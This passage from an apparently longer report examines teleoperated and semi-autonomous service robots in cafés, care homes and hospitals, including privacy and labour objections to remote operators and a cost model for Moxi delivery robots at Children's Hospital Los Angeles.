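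Some pilots wanted to stay with the same guests from the door to the table, as a waiter in another café would. With their help, Barbareschi and colleagues built a system that lets one person connect to as many as four robots at once, and six pilots tried it for an hour with 24 customers. A pilot could speak to guests through the robot at the reception desk while using another robot to wave them to their table. The pilots took turns with the robots at the entrance, at the desk and on the floor, so six people ran about nine robots between them, well short of a fan-out of four. The pilots gained more control over their work, but the café didn't save much labour.

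Pilots have also sold frozen drinks from a machine that they drive around the café. In *Interaction in Remote Peddling Using Avatar Robot by People with Disabilities* (2022), the pilot takes all the initiative, including deciding whom to approach, and the customer holds the cup while the machine pours.

The café is the clearest case of a useful service with almost no robot autonomy. Guests get drinks and company, and pilots get jobs they could not otherwise reach. All six pilots in the 2022 trial had struggled to find satisfactory work, and four had disliked the solitude of other remote jobs. The effects on mood in the first trial were small, with eight improvements and six declines on the days worked by the three busiest pilots. Guests come partly to meet the pilots, and 16 of the 24 customers in the later trial had been there before. A restaurant that only wants plates carried would gain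 nothing from paying a pilot for each robot.

### Objections to remote help

When a remote operator takes over a robot to help it, a stranger can see into somebody's room through its camera. According to Ynetnews' *NEO*, 1X lets owners limit the hours when operators may take control and mark rooms such as bedrooms and bathrooms as off limits, and it promises to blur the face of anyone who doesn't want to appear. These measures may be enough for tidying a living room, but care home residents need much of their help in the bedroom and the bathroom, so barring operators from those rooms would also prevent that help. Residents with dementia may be unable to consent to the camera.

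A human carer also sees residents undressed, but residents can know her, and she doesn't transmit video. Delivery carts raise a smaller privacy problem because they mostly need help in corridors, where a blurred picture is often enough. Even so, Bilge Mutlu, who studied hospital robots with Forlizzi, warned in Communications of the ACM about the legal and privacy issues of letting remote operators see into healthcare settings.

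The second worry is that remote help moves work to wherever wages are lowest. Telexistence's operators in Manila earn between $250 and $315 a month. That is about what a call centre agent earns there, according to Outsource Accelerator, so the job isn't badly paid by local standards. But the headsets can cause cybersickness, a kind of motion sickness. Jose Mari Lanuza of the Sigla Research Center in Manila also says technology firms are in "a race to the bottom" for cheap labour. The founder of Astro Robotics replies that people willing to stack shelves in Japan are hard to find and expensive. Both can be right, and much of the saving may come from the difference in wages rather than from the robot. Remote operation can also open jobs to people who can't leave home, as the avatar café shows.

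Delay matters much more for a robot that touches people than for a cart, which can stop and wait. An operator who sees a resident wince half a second late, and feels nothing through the robot's fingers, can't safely wash or feed him. Remote help is therefore weakest at the tasks care homes most need done.

Operators become less attentive as robots improve, because they spend longer with nothing to do and get less practice. Asking them to watch dozens of screens is worse than using alerts, but alerts only work for failures that the robot detects. The patrol robot that missed a member of staff lying on the floor sent no request for help, and the fan-out formula leaves out such failures.

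Operators also cause problems. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022) cites research in which operators contributed to more than half of robot failures, and *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) cites work on how switching between tasks adds errors and delays. Both papers deal with search and similar missions, which are harder than working in hotel corridors, but these problems are still a good reason to keep the number of robots per operator well below the maximum. Mutlu adds that constantly switching between different types of robot could burn operators out.

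Remote help also makes it easy to overstate a robot's autonomy, since customers can't see who is in control. Even an accurate percentage can mislead, as with Starship's statement that its robots drove "99% autonomously", which could mean that people helped for 36 seconds in every hour or on one trip in a hundred. Buyers would learn more from interventions per hundred tasks and minutes of human time per hour of robot work, including time spent by on-site staff.

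Makers answer many of these complaints by treating remote help as temporary. Every rescue produces a record of a situation the robot couldn't handle and how a person solved it. *Fleet-DAgger* (2022) is about using such interventions to train a whole fleet. Telexistence is giving its recordings to Physical Intelligence, the company behind π0.5, to automate the recoveries its operators now do by hand. In 2026 AWS described training another model on Telexistence's data for a demonstration in May. Telexistence (2025) also plans to put a humanoid in Seven-Eleven stores by 2029. None of these announcements reports that robots in the stores now need fewer rescues, which would show that the method works.

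If the plan works, operators will supply much of what advocates of self-motivated robots expect from exploration. They will prepare a fleet for situations nobody foresaw, but only after the first robot has got stuck in each one. The operators in Manila may lose their jobs as a result. The plan also makes privacy harder to protect, because the company has to keep the recordings. "If we don't have your data, we can't improve the product," Børnich has said, according to Ynetnews.

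## The price of reduced autonomy

Every rescue takes somebody's time, whether a nurse pushes a cart clear or an operator in Manila picks up a dropped can. That time is part of the price of reduced autonomy, meaning everything people lose or pay because a robot does less by itself. More autonomy has a price too, so a buyer has to weigh the two. For the hospital delivery robot Moxi, enough figures are public to attempt the comparison in dollars.

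### What people pay when a robot does less

Hospital staff see only some of the human help a robot gets. Laurel Riek, who studies human-robot interaction at UC San Diego, told Proof News that health workers end up charging the robots and freeing them when they get stuck. The rest of the help is included in the fee hospitals pay. Moxi's maker, Diligent Robotics, earned $9.0 million in 2025 and spent $10.4 million providing the service, according to audited accounts in the *Form 8-K/A* (2026) of Serve Robotics, which bought Diligent in January 2026. That cost includes wages for a remote operating centre and field staff. Depreciation on all the company's equipment came to only $2.5 million, so at least three-quarters of the cost went on people, software and networks.

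Reduced autonomy also makes robots slower. A manager at Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital, told The Robot Report that Moxi was taking just under 30 minutes per task. That is fast enough to deliver linen for the next day, but too slow when a patient in pain needs a pump immediately. Owners also have to adapt their buildings, for example by adjusting a hospital's door timers or removing restaurant tables to make room. The loss of privacy falls mainly on patients and residents, who appear on a remote operator's screen without having chosen the robot.

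The largest cost of reduced autonomy in care homes probably comes from the jobs that robots never attempt, such as washing and feeding residents, but no invoice links this cost to the robots' limits.

Koppel points out that a nurse in a hallway may notice a patient in trouble, which a delivery robot won't. This loss is the hardest to measure, and its size depends on who made the deliveries before the robot and where they went. *Potential of Assistive Robots in Clinical Nursing* (Sommer, Kasbauer and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,830 trips that nurses on two wards in rural Bavaria made with supplies, meals, medicines and other items. Half the trips ended in a patient's room. About 4% needed a nurse's supervision on the way, and in about 3% the nurse had to watch a patient take medicine. If a robot took over all these trips, nurses would make many fewer bedside visits each day.

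Replacing trips between bedsides would reduce what nurses notice, but a robot that saves them longer trips away from the ward could increase it. At Children's Hospital Los Angeles, pharmacy technicians, who are not there to assess patients, used to carry many of the medicines. In the hospital's *Moxi the Robot*, a nurse in the infusion centre who used to run down to the pharmacy several times a day says she now spends more time with patients.

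### What people pay when a robot does more

Development is expensive even for a robot that only carries things between listed points. Diligent spent $6.8 million on research and development in 2025, or about $68,000 for each of its nearly 100 robots. Serve Robotics (2026) paid $29 million in shares for Diligent, which had raised over $100 million, so its investors lost most of their money. The development cost per robot would fall with a larger fleet, because a thousand robots can run the same software as a hundred.

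Each new ability also needs testing, which is much harder if the robot keeps changing itself. New abilities bring new kinds of accidents too. A cart with a speed limit can bump somebody's shin, but a robot that lifts soup off a tray can scald a guest, which worried the Korean owner of the beef-rib soup restaurant.

Responsibility for an accident is less clear when the robot was moving autonomously. If an operator steers a robot into a patient, investigators can check the commands. If the robot's software chose the movement, the maker, the hospital and the supplier of the robot's model can each blame the others. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive settles part of this by covering software and requiring courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale when they decide whether it was defective. But it applies only to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026,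 so no court has yet applied it to a robot that learned unsafe behaviour after sale.

### A year's accounts for one hospital

The costs and savings that a hospital can count fit into one formula:

yearly net value = *D* × (*s* × *w* − *h* × *c*) − *F*

Here *D* is the number of deliveries a year, *s* is the staff time each one saves, and *w* is the hourly wage of the people who would otherwise carry the item. *h* is the time staff spend helping the robot with each delivery, *c* is the hourly cost of that help, and *F* is the yearly fee, which covers the maker's own operators.

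Children's Hospital Los Angeles started using Moxi robots in December 2022. By August 2026, it credited them with over 40,000 deliveries and with saving 16,000 hours of staff time, or about 10,800 deliveries and 4,300 hours a year. The hospital's fee is not public, but Serve expects annual sales of $200,000 to $400,000 per hospital. If the hospital pays that much, the service breaks even when an hour of staff time is worth about $46 to $93, without subtracting any time staff spend helping the robots.

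The median nurse in California earned $67.44 an hour in May 2025, according to Becker's Hospital Review. That is near the middle of the range, and benefits would add to it. But much of the time saved is pharmacy technicians' time, and they earn less.

The table applies the formula to several cases. The four minutes of help per delivery come from Siwek and Świetlicka's simulation, which assumed two minutes for coordination and two for cleaning. This figure excludes loading and handover because a human courier needs those too. The technician's $30 wage is an assumption.

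| Case | Value of time saved | Cost of help | Net value at a $200,000 fee | Net value at a $400,000 fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All credited time, nurse's wage, no help | $290,000 | $0 | +$90,000 | −$110,000 |
| All credited time, nurse's wage, four minutes' help | $290,000 | $49,000 | +$41,000 | −$159,000 |
| Half the credited time, nurse's wage, four minutes' help | $145,000 | $49,000 | −$104,000 | −$304,000 |
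| All credited time, technician's wage, four minutes' help | $129,000 | $22,000 | −$93,000 | −$293,000 |

The robots save the hospital more than they cost only if the fee is low and they save nurses as much time as the hospital says. The Los Angeles fee may well be in the lower part of the range. Diligent's 2025 revenue works out to about $90,000 per robot. The hospital has had two or three robots, so it would pay $180,000 to $270,000 at that average rate.

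The credited time is a bigger problem. If the robots save only half of it, the break-even value of an hour doubles to between $93 and $186, and they may save less than that. In just over four months, the hospital's first two robots made 2,500 deliveries, travelled 132 miles and, by its count, saved 1,620 hours. That is 39 minutes per delivery, although the hospital's own chief pharmacy officer put the saving at 20 to 30 minutes. Walking 132 miles at three miles an hour would take 44 hours. The hospital also says the robots saved 383,000 steps, or about 150 per delivery, which is a walk of a minute or two. Elevators, queues and interruptions would have to account for nearly all the rest. Children's Hospital Association's *Health Care Robots* (2023) gives similarly mismatched figures for the first two months, with 35 miles travelled and 426 hours saved.

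In Sommer and colleagues' study, the average trip took 1.8 minutes, including preparation and interruptions, and 99% took less than 18 minutes. Most of those trips stayed on the ward, so a trip across a large hospital campus would take longer. Still, the Los Angeles totals imply 24 minutes per delivery, which is longer than nearly every trip in the study. If each delivery actually saves five minutes, the robots save 900 hours a year, and the hospital pays at least $200 per hour saved.

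Hospitals still keep paying for the robots. Los Angeles added a third, and Serve Robotics (2026) reports that its hospital customers signed seven multiyear extensions in the first half of the year and two new hospitals joined. These buyers know their own fees and staff, so the formula may leave out something they value. In Los Angeles, the robots keep deliveries going during staff breaks and in the evening, when the pharmacy has fewer people to send. They have also relieved some employees' foot pain.

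When nurses are scarce, an hour of a nurse's time can be worth more than the wage for it. Good Samaritan, one of the hospitals that later stopped using Moxi, had left beds empty because it lacked staff. But a nurse may not be able to do much with time saved two minutes at a time. The saving is easier to use when it all goes to one person. PYMNTS's *Robots Give Hospitals More Capacity Without Adding Beds* (2026) describes a medical assistant at an Indiana cancer centre who used to carry specimens 10 to 15 times a day.

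To Ruth Gelbach, a nurse at Good Samaritan, the hospital seemed to be saying that "the robots were worth spending money on; the nurses weren't." The average American nurse earned $101,420 in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Annual mean wages for the largest occupations, May 2025*. The expected fee would therefore pay for two to four nurses before benefits, or about one and a half to three at California wages. The 4,300 hours credited in Los Angeles equal the paid hours of about two full-time people. Even on the hospital's own figures, hiring is a serious alternative, and a nurse can also respond to a patient in trouble. But the hospital has to find the nurses, and two can't cover every night of the week.

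The amount of work robots get matters as much as how well they do it. Northwestern Medicine's *Digital Robotics Help Clinicians Put Patients First* reports that its four Moxi robots did just over 20 tasks in an average day shift during a pilot. If Northwestern paid Diligent's average revenue per robot and the robots did no work at night, each task would cost nearly $50. The American Nurses Foundation gave ChristianaCare $1.5 million for its robots, according to ChristianaCare's *Meet ‘Moxi’* (2022). If the grant covered the whole cost of the 48,600 deliveries the robots later made, each delivery cost about $31.

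After four months, the two robots in Los Angeles were making 25 to 30 deliveries a day, about half their capacity. They have averaged about 30 since then. With a fixed fee, doubling the deliveries would halve the break-even value of an hour to between $23 and $46, and the robots would need no new abilities. The saving depends on the contract because Diligent charges some customers a fixed subscription, others for the hours a robot is on site, and others only for the hours it is actively working, so this last group doesn't pay for idle robots.

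The fees may not last, since Diligent lost money on the service in 2025 even before paying for research. In Serve Robotics' *Q2 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), finance chief Brian Read says the hospital business has a higher margin and high retention. Costs may have fallen since the purchase, but the margin could be higher than that of Serve's other robots and still be negative. Serve as a whole spent $12.0 million in the second quarter to provide services that brought in $3.2 million. If the hospital robots still cost more to run than they bring in, Serve will eventually have to raise the fee or reduce how much help they need.

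### When an upgrade pays

Some hospitals must decide whether to pay for a version of the robot that does more by itself. Let *R* be the expected yearly cost of accidents, and let *D′*, *h′*, *F′* and *R′* be the values after the upgrade. Subtracting the old net value from the new one gives the gain:

*D* × (*h* − *h′*) × *c* + (*D′* − *D*) × (*s* × *w* − *h′* × *c*) − (*F′* − *F*) − (*R′* − *R*)

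In words, the upgrade is worthwhile if the help it saves on existing deliveries, plus the value of the new jobs it makes possible, exceeds the added cost and risk. New jobs that save a different amount of time from the old ones need their own value of *s*. The hospital should also check whether it could get the same benefit more cheaply, for example by repairing a door.

Reliable elevator use is likely to pass this test. At an assumed $25 an hour for seven hours each weekday, the helper who got ChristianaCare's three robots through the busy elevators would cost about $45,000 a year. An upgrade that made the helper unnecessary would be worth up to $15,000 a year per robot, even without extra deliveries. Engineers can count successful rides and practise at night. The main added risk is that a robot blocks or traps passengers, as one did in Tacoma. A hospital with a spare service elevator could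 avoid much of that risk without buying the upgrade.

Grasping objects could be worth more, but only if the robot does it well enough. If Moxi could take a bag of fluid off a shelf on the next ward, it would save a nurse the three-minute trip that ChristianaCare describes. Thirty such trips a day would save about 550 hours a year, worth $37,000 at the California wage. A hospital should pay no more than that a year for the ability.

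Failures would quickly reduce that saving. If a successful fetch saves *m* minutes and a failed one wastes *f* minutes of somebody's time, the robot saves time only if its success rate is above *f*/(*m* + *f*). If it brings the wrong bag and sorting this out takes ten minutes, the success rate has to exceed 77%. If the robot detects the failure at once and alerts the nurse, only two minutes may be lost, and the success rate need only exceed 40%. GPT-6.2 Astra's 41% in XDOF's test on real robot arms is barely above this lower threshold. A robot that detects its own failures could therefore be worth buying well before one that seldom fails. This applies to tubing and linen, but a mistake with medicines can do much worse than waste time, so the required success rate is far higher.

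Self-generated goals do badly under the rule. They would reduce the need for human help only slightly, because the failures reported from hospitals seldom came from a missing goal. They might lead the robot to useful work that nobody had thought of, but a hospital can't estimate the value of such work beforehand. It can't estimate the added risk either, because the robot's possible actions are not limited to a list.

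The everyday cost might be small. If courier B, the imagined robot with a drive of its own, made 1% of the 10,800 deliveries late and staff spent 20 minutes tracking down each one, the hospital would lose 36 hours of staff time a year, or about $2,400. A rare incident would be far more expensive. If a robot searched one patient's bag and the hospital withdrew the robot, it would lose the whole service.

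Idle robots have time for extra work, but the pharmacy can fill those hours by giving them more errands. Letting robots set their own goals would be worthwhile only if they chose extra work better than the staff could, or if robots that had explored for themselves needed much less help than robots trained for assigned tasks. Nobody has yet compared the two kinds of robot in a working hospital.

### One general machine or several narrow ones

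Some people expect general robots to outcompete narrow ones because one machine could do many jobs. The best argument for this is that narrow robots are idle much of the time. Each of Kura Sushi's drink robots works for little more than an hour a day. A general robot could bring drinks at lunchtime, fold towels in the afternoon and clean the kitchen at night, which would spread its price over many more hours.

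General robots aren't expensive compared with specialized ones. The home humanoid NEO costs about $4,000 more than a BellaBot tray carrier, but its $499 monthly fee is half the rent of a Servi+ and a small fraction of the $7,500 a month that Diligent earns per Moxi. Although NEO's price is for a home rather than a hospital and may not cover 1X's costs, the price of a humanoid body is no longer a good reason to prefer a cart.

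Companies also have to show that narrow robots can support a business. Serve's losses suggest that one kind of delivery may not bring in enough revenue to pay for a fleet. Its sidewalk robots also carry advertisements, which requires no autonomy. Advertisements made up nearly half of the revenue from food delivery in the second quarter of 2026.

The main argument against general robots is that they still fail too often. Figure's humanoid succeeded in only 56% of its household-chore trials, and IFR notes that humanoids often need a teleoperator. Operators' wages quickly use up a low subscription fee. If a NEO owner books an operator for two hours a week and 1X pays that operator $20 an hour, the wages are about $173 a month, a third of the fee.

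A success rate of 56% may be good enough for chores where failure does little harm, but it would be unacceptable for feeding a resident. If tidying up saves ten minutes and a failed attempt wastes two, a robot saves time overall as long as it succeeds more than 17% of the time. However, Figure also counted a trial as a failure if a person had to step in for safety. If the owner has to stand by in case that happens, the robot saves no time. A general robot would be useful before it was reliable if people could safely leave it alone with harmless chores.

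Timing is one reason to use several specialised machines instead of one humanoid. Restaurants need many plates carried at the same hour, and one humanoid can't serve three tables or watch twelve bedrooms at once. The Spanish patrol robot missed three falls partly because it couldn't watch every bedroom at the same time. A bed sensor rarely detects anything, but it has to be there all night. Shape matters too, since shelves on wheels can carry several bowls of soup and can't trip.

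Makers can also combine general software with specialised bodies. Serve plans to run Moxi and its sidewalk robots on the same navigation software, so that each learns from the other's experience. Black and colleagues' housework robot learned mostly from data from other kinds of robot and the web. Sharing software and data spreads the cost of development over many jobs, which is much of the economic case for generality, without requiring one machine to do them all.

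Narrow robots will probably keep the jobs that are frequent or that several people need done at once, such as carrying plates and watching beds. General robots have a better chance at jobs too rare to justify a dedicated machine, such as fetching a blanket or picking up a dropped walking stick. The costs of general robots are falling fast, and Playground thinks the computing for a hard task could fall to $12 within a year. A California nurse earns that in just under eleven minutes, so the robot would then be worth using for a long chore but not for a quick trip to the linen cupboard.
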